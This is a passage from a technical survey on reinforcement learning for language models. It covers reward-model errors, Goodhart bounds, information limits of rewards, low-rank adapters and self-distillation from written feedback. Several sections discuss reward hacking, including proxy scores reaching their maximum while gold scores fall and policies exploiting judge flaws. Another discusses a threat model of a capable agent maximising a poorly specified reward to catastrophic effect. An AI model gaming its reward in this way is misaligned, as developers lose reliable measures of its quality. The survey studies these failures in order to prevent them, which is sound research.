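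The last column shows a possible remedy. Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average of $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over the policy's own answers, so it heavily penalises making a very rare answer much more common. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that limiting Rényi divergence keeps the reward gain finite for a broad family of heavy tails, though that family doesn't include the power law in this example. In their experiments, proxy and gold rewards agreed better with a Rényi penalty than with a KL penalty.

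If true quality has no upper limit and the reward's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) similarly concludes that optimisation stays useful when true quality has a heavier tail than the error, but may become harmful when the error's tail is heavier.

Independence is the weak point. Suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the judge is accurate except on mediocre answers, those within one standard deviation of the average, where its errors have a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but nearly all of the highest scores go to mediocre answers. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore cannot raise average quality without limit. (Kwa and colleagues, who devised the example, say that average quality tends to 0, but it should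 tend to 1, the top of the noisy range.)

The same paper also measured the tails of real reward models. The scores that a 7-billion-parameter model gave to 16,000 Llama outputs looked roughly normally distributed. An automated search found text with higher scores, but the text was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. The paper found no sign of catastrophic errors, but it tested only two reward models and the search could cover only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

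A bounded reward also rules out this failure, and many of the judges in earlier sections give bounded scores, such as 0 to 9 or the share of a rubric's points. If proxy reward and true quality both lie between 0 and 1, a KL divergence of 0.02 can change the average of either by at most 0.1. But the KL divergence is often much larger than 0.02. Liu and colleagues saw proxy scores reach their maximum of 9 while gold scores fell, so reward hacking doesn't require heavy tails.

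### How many bits would a safe reward need?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a reward must contain to be safe for an extremely capable agent to maximise. They study rewards that depend on outcomes and not on the actions that led to them. Their definition of catastrophe uses two baselines:

- **Contemporary value** ($V_0$) is the best average true reward from a policy chosen without any knowledge of the world or the designer's aims. A robot with an untrained controller, for example, falls over and does neither good nor harm.
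- **Primordial value** ($\bar V$) is the average true reward when a highly capable agent maximises a reward that contains no information about those aims. Marklund and colleagues expect this to be much worse, because the agent could rearrange the world in pursuit of an arbitrary goal.

A catastrophe is an average true reward below a threshold $V^\dagger$, which lies between these baselines. If $r^*$ is the true reward and $\hat r$ the proxy, avoiding catastrophe requires

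$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{p}\; D\!\left(V^\dagger \,\big\|\, \bar V + \bar\sigma/2\right)$$

The left side is the number of bits of information the proxy contains about the true reward. $D$ is the KL divergence between two biased coins with these probabilities of heads, and $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the primordial case. Attainability, $p$, is the average chance across possible environments that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, for the outcome where this average is highest.

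If $V^\dagger$ is 0.5 and $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ is 0.01, $D$ is about 2.3 bits. With an attainability of one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. Attainability matters because the designer must specify the reward before anyone knows which outcomes will be possible. If each safe outcome has a one in 1,000 chance of being possible, the designer must identify about 1,000 of them to expect one to be possible.

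Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is far larger. For a coding agent, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a safe reward might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. They give these figures as illustrations and did not measure them. With the threshold at 0.5, $D$ reaches one terabyte only if $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ is about $2^{-16{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$.

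### Does the bound apply to a pretrained judge?

The bound counts all the information in the proxy, including what a judge learned in pretraining. A set of 22,000 preference labels contains at most 22,000 bits. A judge with 8 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, could hold up to 128 billion bits, though only some would concern human aims. That might be enough for the 290-megabyte example, but it would be far too little if the requirement is millions of terabytes. Several of the theorem's assumptions don't hold for such a judge, which is a better reply to the bound than the amount of information learned in pretraining.

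The theorem treats the value of each outcome as an independent random draw, so knowing that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about a similar one. Human values have far more structure, so a judge that has learned why deceiving a patient is wrong can recognise many deceptions it has never seen. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to judges that generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. They argue that the bound could remain just as large, because all the outcomes in a group might be possible or impossible together. That seems less likely for broad groups, such as honest answers, since some honest answer is usually possible even when a particular one isn't.

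The theorem also assumes that the proxy contains no information about the environment beyond what the true reward implies. A pretrained judge has learned from text about the actual world, so it doesn't need separate instructions for every world that might have existed. Similarly, the theorem assumes that the true reward is independent of what is attainable, but people mostly form preferences about things that can happen.

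When a judge scores only the text of an answer, attainability is 1, because the policy can produce any text within its length limit. The multiplier $1/p$ then disappears, and the bound in the example falls to 2.3 bits. In this setting, the bound is large only if acceptable answers are extremely rare. The bound is more relevant to agents whose rewards depend on the consequences of their actions.

None of this proves that a pretrained judge is safe. Its knowledge helps only if it affects the scores of the answers the policy finds.

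### Stopping in time

Developers can avoid some of the theorems' assumptions by changing how they train:

| Result | Assumption that limited training relaxes | Assumption that updates and ground-truth checks relax |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted attributes | Optimisation continues to the end | The reward never changes |
| Unhackable rewards | Every pair of policies matters | One proxy must work for all policies |
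| Heavy-tailed errors | None, if the limit is a KL penalty | Extreme errors go uncorrected |
| Bits for a safe reward | The agent fully maximises the proxy | The designer fixes the proxy in advance |

Marklund and colleagues proved that limited optimisation can be useful even when the proxy contains very little information. For any positive number of bits of information, some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure do better than the contemporary value, provided that the best uninformed policies are not all equally good. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". The result doesn't establish how large the improvement is or how to find the right pressure.

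*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a more specific rule for when to stop optimising. The rule requires a measure of how far apart two rewards are. Numerical distance is unsuitable because, as *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* explains, two rewards can be numerically close but rank policies in opposite orders, or far apart but rank them identically. Karwowski and colleagues instead treat each reward as a vector and measure the angle between the two, after removing differences that cannot affect how policies rank. If the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

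"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" represents the set of possible policies as a solid with flat faces. Training first moves the policy in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a face, it has to turn and move along that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward. In the paper's experiments with small artificial worlds, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases.

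If the angle is at most $\theta$, their rule is to stop once

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{distance moved}} \;<\; \sin\theta \times \text{greatest possible gain per unit of distance}$$

If the developer assumes an angle of at most 30 degrees between the proxy and the true reward, training stops when the proxy is rising at less than half its greatest possible rate. Beyond that point, at least one possible true reward within that angle would start to fall. The rule prevented every decline in the experiments, but it stopped training early enough to lose an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The guarantee fails if the real angle is larger than the developer assumed. The rule also measures distance by how often the policy takes each action in each state, which is hard to estimate for a language model.

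### Updating the reward and checking the truth

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study the case where the person can change the reward at regular intervals. If the machine might wreck an attribute the reward omits for a tiny gain, the only safe choice is to switch the machine off immediately. They therefore assume an efficient machine, which sacrifices omitted attributes only as much as it needs to raise the rewarded ones. The person can then reward whatever currently adds the most value per unit of resource, and update the reward before the machine goes too far. In the example with two attributes, this means rewarding completeness until it reaches 7.07.

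If the machine can also hold the omitted attributes constant, repeated updates lead to the best possible state. Both results require the person to know which attributes matter most at each stage, and this may be the hardest part. In the role-play experiment by Li and colleagues, only a reward that changed during training helped, which is consistent with the theory.

With updates, the designer also doesn't need to plan for every possible world in advance. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the designer could comment on the agent's actual behaviour and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of. They leave open whether this would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

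Occasional checks against the truth can help. Karwowski and colleagues note that expert judgements could be used to estimate the angle for their stopping rule, and Rentschler and Roberts largely prevented a collapse by showing the judge the correct answer to 1% of the training problems. Random checks are less useful against rare errors. If a policy exploits the judge in one answer in 100,000, checking 1,000 random answers has only about a 1% chance of finding a case, whereas checking the highest-scoring answers would probably find one quickly. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) found that the flaws a policy will exploit first can often be predicted before training, so developers may also be able to focus their checks in advance.

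## How much can a model learn from one number per attempt?

Even a reward that matches the true goal perfectly reaches the policy as a single number per attempt. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, even if the attempt runs to thousands of tokens, so reinforcement learning gets very little information for the amount of text it generates. A policy can still improve a lot over many attempts, and pass-or-fail rewards have produced large gains. A pretrained model may also need very few bits to do much better. In one experiment, most of the gain was stored in 26 bytes.

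### Counting the bits

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is before it arrives. If a reward $r$ takes its possible values with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$, its entropy in bits is

$$H(r) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A learner cannot get more information from a reward than this, because a result it could have predicted adds nothing.

| Reward | Most information per attempt |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail, 50% success rate | 1 bit |
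| Pass or fail, 10% or 90% success rate | 0.47 bits |
| Pass or fail, 1% or 99% success rate | 0.08 bits |
| Whole-number score from 0 to 9 | 3.3 bits |
| Ten yes-or-no criteria, reported separately | 10 bits |
| Ten yes-or-no criteria, added with equal weights | 3.5 bits |

The last figure assumes that all eleven totals are equally likely. If each criterion instead has an independent 50% chance of being met, the separate verdicts carry 10 bits but their sum carries only 2.7, because totals near five are much more likely than totals near zero or ten.

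Entropy also overstates how much information a fallible judge provides about quality. Suppose half of the attempts are good and the judge gets a random 20% of its verdicts wrong. Each verdict still has one bit of entropy, but only 0.28 bits are information about quality, and the rest is noise. If the mistakes follow a pattern instead, part of the rest is information about the judge's weaknesses, which the policy can also learn.

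Entropy doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between rewards. Two equally likely rewards of 0.501 and 0.500 carry one bit, just as 1 and 0 do, but Razin and colleagues showed that training with the plain gradient is far slower with the first pair.

### Why a long update adds nothing

One update can change billions of parameters, which looks like much more than one bit. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from an AI company, proves that it isn't. Let $f$ be the unknown rule that scores attempts, $y$ an attempt, $r$ its reward and $g$ the resulting update. Given the training so far,

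$$I(g;f) \;\leq\; I\big((y,r);f\big) \;=\; I(r;f\,|\,y) \;\leq\; H(r)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The first step holds because the training program computes $g$ from $y$ and $r$, and computation cannot add information. The second holds because the policy wrote $y$ using only what it had already learned, so $y$ alone reveals nothing new about the rule. The attempt fixes the direction of the update, and the reward decides only how far to move along it and whether to go forwards or backwards.

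Verdicts on several attempts at one prompt can carry more information than a verdict on one attempt, but often not much more. If a maths problem has one correct answer and 16 attempts produce only three different answers, the verdicts can show which of the three is right or that none is, which makes four possibilities, or at most 2 bits.

### Learning with very few parameters

If rewards carry so little information, a small set of adjustable numbers should hold it. Thinking Machines Lab tested this with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model and learns a compact correction to each weight matrix. At rank 1, the smallest setting, the correction is one column of numbers multiplied by one row. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, but its rank-1 correction has 8,192 adjustable numbers.

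Training a rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B with right-or-wrong rewards reached the same peak accuracy as training every parameter, on two sets of maths problems. The learning curves were almost identical at every adapter size with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and harder problems. In supervised training, however, small adapters fell behind once the data exceeded their capacity.

The lab explains the difference by counting bits. One run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so its rewards carried at most about 320,000 bits, while the rank-1 Llama adapter had about 3 million parameters. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, later measured how much adapters can store by training them to memorise random sequences, and found that rank-1 adapters on Qwen2.5 models stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter. At that rate, the Llama adapter would have room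 for roughly 20 times the information in the rewards.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. Their adapters have as few as one adjustable number, and these numbers set how strongly to apply fixed, randomly chosen changes to the model's weights. The table gives the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems:

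| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 (26 bytes) | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The 15-point gain from training 13 parameters probably overstates how much mathematics the model learned. In a second experiment with harder training problems, the same model started at 88.2% on the same test, and training 13 parameters raised its score to 91.8%. Part of the first gain may therefore come from learning details such as the answer format.

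The average over six maths benchmarks is more convincing. It rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained parameters, 53.2% with 196 and 55.2% with all 7.6 billion, so training 13 parameters produced about two thirds of the gain from training them all. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and mainly had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. They tested only mathematics, and Llama models needed roughly ten times as many parameters as Qwen models for the same performance.

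### A small result can take a large search

The 26 bytes are the size of the result, not the amount of information needed to find it. The GSM8K training made three passes over 7,500 problems with four attempts at each, or 90,000 attempts in total. The rewards for those attempts could carry more than 400 times as many bits as the 13 parameters hold.

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained ordinary adapters by reinforcement learning, then trained tiny ones to imitate them. The tiny adapters kept 84% to 97% of the performance and were on average 14,796 times as compressible. In mathematics, tiny adapters trained by imitation earned about 10% more reward than tiny adapters trained directly by reinforcement learning for the same number of steps. Similarly, *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that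 an adapter less than 0.5% of the model's size, trained on 100 problems to imitate a reinforcement-learned model, matched that model's accuracy on two maths tests.

It is less clear that the low bit count is *why* small adapters suffice. If it were, rewards with more information should need larger adapters. Gernitis, in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 student project at Stanford, tested this on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that began at 37.5% accuracy:

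| Reward | Rank-1 adapter | Every parameter |
|---|---|---|
| One per answer, for correctness | 55.0% | 55.3% |
| One per reasoning step, for plausibility (peak) | 46.7% | 48.3% |
| One per token, for similarity to a larger model | 42.7% | 42.0% |

The rank-1 adapter kept up in all three cases, which counts against the explanation. But each run had only 1,600 attempts of at most 1,536 tokens, so even the per-token reward covered fewer than 2.5 million tokens. An adapter with roughly a million parameters may have been able to store most of that information.

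The reward with the fewest bits trained the most accurate policy, probably because it was the only one that checked the answer. The per-step reward led the policy to write more and more steps until it stopped giving final answers, and its accuracy fell to zero.

### The cost at frontier scale

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares the information per token in pretraining and reinforcement learning. In pretraining, each token provides up to 16 bits at first and perhaps 3 bits later, once the model predicts text well. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning model may write over 10,000 tokens before it gets a pass or fail, which comes to less than 0.0001 bits per token. On software tasks that take a person more than an hour, an attempt might take a million tokens. Ord estimates that reinforcement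 learning provides between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information per hour of computation than pretraining.

These are upper limits, and Ord cautions that a model may not absorb all the available information in either kind of training. The bits also differ in value, because whether an attempt succeeded almost always matters for the task, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment rarely does. Ord guesses that the shortage affects breadth more than depth, so that reinforcement learning can make a model excellent at the tasks it practises but yields fewer of the unplanned abilities that came with pretraining. The bit count is consistent with that guess but cannot confirm it.

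### Rare successes and facts the policy cannot guess

Entropy is an average over outcomes that can carry very different amounts of information. At a 1% success rate, a failure carries about 0.015 bits and a success about 6.6. A one-in-a-million success carries 20 bits and should change the policy much more than a routine one. GRPO gives rarer successes more weight to some extent. A lone success in a group of eight gets an advantage of +2.65, whereas each of four successes gets +1. But the policy has to produce a success before it can learn from it, and at a one-in-a-million success rate, an attempt provides only 0.00002 bits on average.

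Tan and colleagues compared how well supervised learning and GRPO teach a model facts. They planted random numbers as secrets in some of the training answers and trained the same adapter with each method. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets and 60% in eight-digit ones. GRPO stored none, because the policy rarely or never earned a reward by guessing a secret. One supervised example supplies all 26.6 bits of a random eight-digit number, while finding the number by trial and error takes tens of millions of guesses.

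Learning little from each attempt can be an advantage for ordinary skills. On three-digit addition, a model trained with GRPO reached the same accuracy as one trained with supervised learning, while storing about a third as much information specific to the training examples.

### Two errors with the same score

*STRIDE* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies the entropy argument to the guidance a policy would need to correct its reasoning. The reward $r$ can carry no more information about the ideal guidance $Z$ than its own entropy ($I(r;Z) \leq H(r)$), which is at most one bit for a pass-or-fail reward. The paper's example is the equation $2x + 5 = 13$. One attempt moves the 5 across with the wrong sign and writes $2x = 13 + 5$, while another skips the algebra and writes $x = 3$. Both steps score 0.2, although they need different corrections.

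They present this as an application of rate-distortion theory, the study of how many bits it takes to convey something to a given accuracy. But they never calculate how many bits a correction needs, so although the inequality shows that a pass-or-fail reward carries little information, it doesn't show that this is too little for a correction.

Their training method adds written comments from a second model, which checks each step of the first model's solutions to maths problems. When every attempt at a problem fails and the checker detects the failure, the first model tries again from several points up to the first error, with the comments in its prompt. On the MATH-500 benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 84.6%, compared with 74.6% for ordinary GRPO and at most 75.2% for GRPO with extra computing time. A Llama model gained less, scoring 70.4% against 66.8%.

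The comments improved the result by changing which attempts the policy made, not by putting more bits into the reward. Each retry still received only a pass or fail for its final answer, and the checker also learned from right-or-wrong rewards. On problems where every ordinary attempt had failed, 6.8% of retries succeeded, which raises the information in a verdict from zero to about 0.36 bits. Restarting from several points without comments produced nearly half of the gain, scoring 79.1%. When Zhang and colleagues added the checker's step-by-step scores to the reward, the result fell to 82.6%. The next section describes methods that train the policy on the text itself.

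### Why a few bits can be enough

Twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one item from a million. If a pretrained model already has a thousand ways of approaching a problem, picking the best takes as little as 10 bits. Learning all thousand from scratch would take vastly more, but pretraining has already supplied them. This explains how a policy can improve within a few hundred steps, and also why reinforcement learning on pass-or-fail rewards would be a hopeless way to teach a model English. (Whether such training only ever selects among existing abilities is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

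The bits a reward provides are also about whether the attempt succeeded. Text prediction, by contrast, trains a model to get every word right, including many that don't affect whether a solution works. Morris and colleagues argue that supervised training has to store useful structure and irrelevant detail alike, because demonstrations don't indicate which is which. In reinforcement learning, features that lead to success keep coinciding with high rewards over many attempts, while the effects of irrelevant features tend to cancel out.

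Training on a target for every token doesn't automatically avoid the limit. A developer could fine-tune the policy on its own successful attempts, token by token. But a pass-or-fail check selects those attempts, so each attempt the policy makes still contributes at most one bit of information about the task.

### A limit on speed

The entropy bound implies a minimum number of attempts. Suppose an improvement takes 1,000 bits. With pass-or-fail rewards, the policy needs at least 1,000 attempts if it succeeds half the time and about 12,400 if it succeeds 1% of the time. If it never succeeds, no number of attempts is enough. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning run on a pretrained model made 5.3 million attempts, so even a small fraction of a bit from each could add up to a large change.

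Developers can get more information per attempt by choosing problems that the policy solves about half the time. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) makes the general point that efficiency depends on what information an agent seeks, how it seeks it and what it retains. Developers can also change what the policy learns from. Thinking Machines Lab stresses that the limit of one bit per attempt is not fundamental to reinforcement learning and may apply only to policy-gradient methods with a single reward at the end. An agent that also learned to predict how its environment responds could learn far more from the same attempt, and a yes-or-no reward for each of 1,000 steps could carry up to 1,000 bits.

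How good the final policy is depends on which answers the reward favours and whether the policy ever produces them, so more information per attempt does not guarantee a better result. Given enough attempts, a reliable pass-or-fail check can train a better policy than a detailed score with a consistent bias.

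## Does written feedback train a better policy than a score?

GRPO trains on one number per attempt, so it cannot use the content of an error message or a critique. Several methods from 2026 train the policy on the text itself. They often learn faster than GRPO, and on some tasks they produce a better policy. But the best-known method did worse than GRPO on new coding problems and hard mathematics. Only a few experiments cover tasks without ground truth, where written feedback would be most useful.

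### From an error message to an advantage for every token

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduce a method called SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization). It relies on the fact that a language model often makes better predictions when its prompt contains relevant information. Training repeats four steps:

1. The policy attempts a problem, and the environment returns written feedback.
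2. The training program adds the feedback to the prompt and runs the same model over the same attempt, without generating anything new.
3. At each position, it compares the probabilities of possible next tokens with and without the feedback.
4. The update moves the policy, which sees only the original prompt, towards the probabilities it gave with the feedback in view.

The model with the feedback in its prompt is the "self-teacher". Written beside GRPO's advantage (here without the division by the standard deviation), SDPO's is

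$$A^{\text{GRPO}}_{i} = r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r), \qquad A^{\text{SDPO}}_{i,t}(v) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f_i, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{i,<t})}$$

where $f_i$ is the feedback on attempt $i$, $v$ is a possible token at position $t$, and $y_{i,<t}$ is the attempt up to that point.

In one of the paper's examples, a program crashes and the feedback gives the error message "ZeroDivisionError: division by zero", the line number (73) and the input that caused the crash. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that at this line the policy gave 80% to a token that begins the division and 5% to "if", which would begin a check for zero. With the feedback added to the policy's context, these become 20% and 60%. The advantages are then −1.39 for the division and +2.48 for "if". In parts of the program unrelated to the crash, the probabilities hardly change, so the advantages stay near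 zero.

If one of eight attempts passes, GRPO gives every token in this failed program an advantage of −0.125, including the tokens in its correct lines. If all eight fail, the advantage is zero. SDPO can learn from the crash in both cases, and it can raise the probability of "if" even though the policy didn't write it.

The written feedback is therefore not limited to one bit per attempt, as a pass-or-fail reward is. But GRPO computes its advantages from the reward, so its updates raise the reward on average. SDPO's updates do so only if the model interprets the feedback correctly, a bias that Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge.

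### Faster learning on code and science

Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 131 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench v6. Accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. Its lead was small for the smallest Qwen3 models and grew with model size. With an older Qwen2.5 model of 1.5 billion parameters, SDPO did worse than GRPO. SDPO probably works better with larger models because they are better at using information in their prompts.

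The self-teacher's prompt could include error messages and a successful solution from another attempt at the same problem. In runs of 60 steps, accuracy was 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with successful solutions alone, and 48.3% with both. Error messages alone did no better than GRPO, although the GRPO run was somewhat longer.

Another test averaged SDPO's advantages over each attempt, so that every token in an attempt received the same advantage, as in GRPO. This version beat GRPO but did worse than full SDPO, so part of the gain came from what the feedback contained and part from applying it token by token.

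SDPO can also learn before its first success, unlike GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward. Hübotter and colleagues took nine problems that Qwen3-8B had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts, and trained a separate copy of the model on each. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of cases. Sampling repeatedly from the original model succeeded in 41.5% of cases, and keeping earlier feedback in a long conversation succeeded in 35.6%.

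### Training on revisions and critiques

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, have the policy revise its answer after reading a critique. Users usually want a good answer on the first try, so the aim is to improve the first attempt. One of their two methods trains the policy to produce the revised answer $y_1$ from the original prompt $x_0$, without the critique:

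$$\text{update} \;\propto\; \big(R(y_1) - \bar R_0\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x_0)$$

Here $R(y_1)$ is the revision's reward and $\bar R_0$ is the average reward of the first attempts. If one of eight first attempts is correct and all eight revisions are correct, each revision gets an advantage of 0.875. Comparing the revisions only with one another would give each an advantage of zero. Unlike SDPO, this method still uses the reward to decide whether to reinforce an answer.

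Their other method adds to ordinary reinforcement learning by also training the policy to predict the critique, token by token, from the prompt and its attempt. This gives the policy something to learn from even when every attempt fails.

The policy was Llama-3.1-8B, and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters wrote the critiques. The scores below are for first attempts, made without a critique. "GRPO with revisions" rewards both the first answer and the revised one.

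| Test | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with revisions | Training on revised answers | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzle) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix (puzzle) | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path (puzzle) | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500, trained on DAPO problems | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
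| MATH-500, trained on DeepMath problems | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| LitBench (stories, out of 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (varied writing, out of 10) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The largest gains were on puzzles, where the test problems closely resemble the training problems. The gains in mathematics were smaller but more informative, because the training and test problems came from different datasets. When Song and colleagues replaced the critique with only a statement of whether the answer was correct, training on revisions worked less well, so the content of the critiques mattered. But the critic was about 30 times as large as the policy, and its critiques may have passed on knowledge that the policy lacked. Repeating the experiment with a critic the same size as the policy would show how much of the gain depends on that extra knowledge.

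The creative-writing scores come from language-model judges. A competing method that optimised text without training the policy scored 8.25 on LitBench but 5.30 on WritingBench, below the untrained model's score. A high LitBench score is therefore weak evidence of better writing in general. On WritingBench, the two methods beat GRPO with revisions by 0.42 and 0.10 points.

### Results on unseen problems

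The LiveCodeBench result for SDPO has a serious weakness. Hübotter and colleagues trained the policy on all 131 problems, using half of each problem's test cases, then evaluated it on the same problems with all the test cases. The extra test cases help check whether a program is correct, but they don't show whether the policy can solve problems it wasn't trained on.

Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, divided the problems into two halves, trained on one and tested on the other. They ran each method four times for 200 steps. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points:

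| Model | SDPO, practised problems with unseen test cases | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

Training with SDPO greatly improved performance on the training problems but not on others. Even on the training problems, SDPO was ahead of GRPO on the Qwen3 models at 80 steps, about where the original comparison ended, but GRPO overtook it after roughly 160. The earlier finding that SDPO's lead grows with model size relied on the same reused problems, so it may only show that larger models learn a fixed set of problems faster from feedback.

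In science and tool use, Hübotter and colleagues used separate test questions, and SDPO averaged 70.2% against 66.6% for GRPO. Adhinarta and colleagues found similar averages for the two methods after 200 steps (66.1% and 67.0%), but large differences outside the training subject. Training Qwen3-8B on chemistry raised its chemistry score from 41.3% to 77.7% with SDPO and to 68.9% with GRPO. Its average score in the other four areas fell by 16.6 points with SDPO and rose by 1.6 with GRPO. Training on biology, physics or materials science produced the same pattern, but training on tool use did not.

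### Does the policy learn from the text?

A gain from self-distillation doesn't prove that the policy learned from the feedback. A related method, OPSD (On-Policy Self-Distillation), gives the self-teacher a reference solution to a maths problem. The experiments used Qwen3 models, which can reason at length before answering ("thinking on") or answer more directly ("thinking off"). The self-teacher had thinking on and the policy had it off, so access to the solution was not the only difference between them.

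Adhinarta and colleagues varied both differences. The table gives Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on three maths competitions with thinking off, where the untrained model scores 19.3%:

| What the self-teacher saw | Self-teacher with thinking on | Self-teacher with thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| The correct reference solution | 33.1% | 19.5% |
| A solution to a different problem | 33.2% | 19.1% |
| No solution | 44.6% | 20.4% |

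Giving the self-teacher the solution had no measurable benefit, and the policy did best when the self-teacher had none. The policy had learned to think at length even with thinking turned off, and many of its answers contained a stray end-of-thinking marker.

They also measured whether the updates pointed in a useful direction. If the self-teacher matched the optimal policy from the section on single scores, its updates would follow the gradient of the average reward (the policy gradient). They compared each method's update with the policy gradient on unseen problems, using a measure that runs from −1 (opposite) to +1 (identical). GRPO scored +0.121 and SDPO −0.167 for Qwen3-8B on code, while for Olmo GRPO scored +0.422 and SDPO +0.062.

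These scores describe only the start of training and don't always predict the result. On mathematics, OPSD scored −0.160 with a thinking self-teacher and the correct solution, yet it raised accuracy from 19.3% to 33.1%. The trained models' accuracy on new problems is stronger evidence against SDPO than the direction of its updates is.

### When the policy stops expressing doubt

A self-teacher that has seen the solution doesn't need to express doubt or check its work, but the policy still does because it must solve the problem without the solution. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, counted uses of ten words that signal doubt or checking, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". On 100 fairly hard maths problems, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model used an average of 182.5 of these words in 13,054 tokens. With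 the full solution in its prompt, it used 8.8 in 1,873 tokens.

They fine-tuned one copy of the model on 800 correct answers written without help and another on 800 correct answers written with the solution in view. On the 2024 AIME, an American math competition, the original model scored 54.8%, the first copy 51.0% and the second 20.2%. Although all the training answers were correct, the ones written with the solution in view were confident, and they taught the second copy to skip checks that it needed when no solution was available.

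SDPO had a similar effect. With full solutions as feedback, it reduced this model's AIME accuracy by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly. Removing the long reasoning from the solutions made the drop smaller. SDPO's shorter answers had looked like an advantage in chemistry and coding, where they averaged less than a third the length of GRPO's and were often more accurate.

Kim and colleagues tested whether the lost hesitation causes the damage by running GRPO with a penalty on the ten words. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than with SDPO. This supports their explanation, but a blanket penalty on words such as "check" and "actually" may do other harm.

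The variety of training problems also matters. When trained on up to 128 maths problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores with much shorter answers. With 512, it fell behind GRPO even on the training score. Kim and colleagues argue that a policy needs to hesitate on new problems but not on familiar ones. This may explain why SDPO did well on chemistry, where the 2,400 questions come from only six main types.

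The risk also depends on the policy. The Llama model that Song and colleagues trained is not a long-reasoning model, so it probably expressed less hesitation to begin with. Their method also reinforces a revision only if it is better than the average first attempt. Either difference could explain why their policies improved in mathematics, but nobody has compared the two methods directly.

### Teaching the model to read feedback

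SDPO assumes that the model already knows how to use feedback. Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, train that skill too. Their method, VPD, alternates between two updates. One trains the self-teacher on attempts whose outcome is known. It increases the ratio

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x, f)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

for successful attempts and decreases it for failed ones, so that reading the feedback makes good attempts look more likely and bad ones less likely. The other update trains the policy to match the improved self-teacher, as in SDPO.

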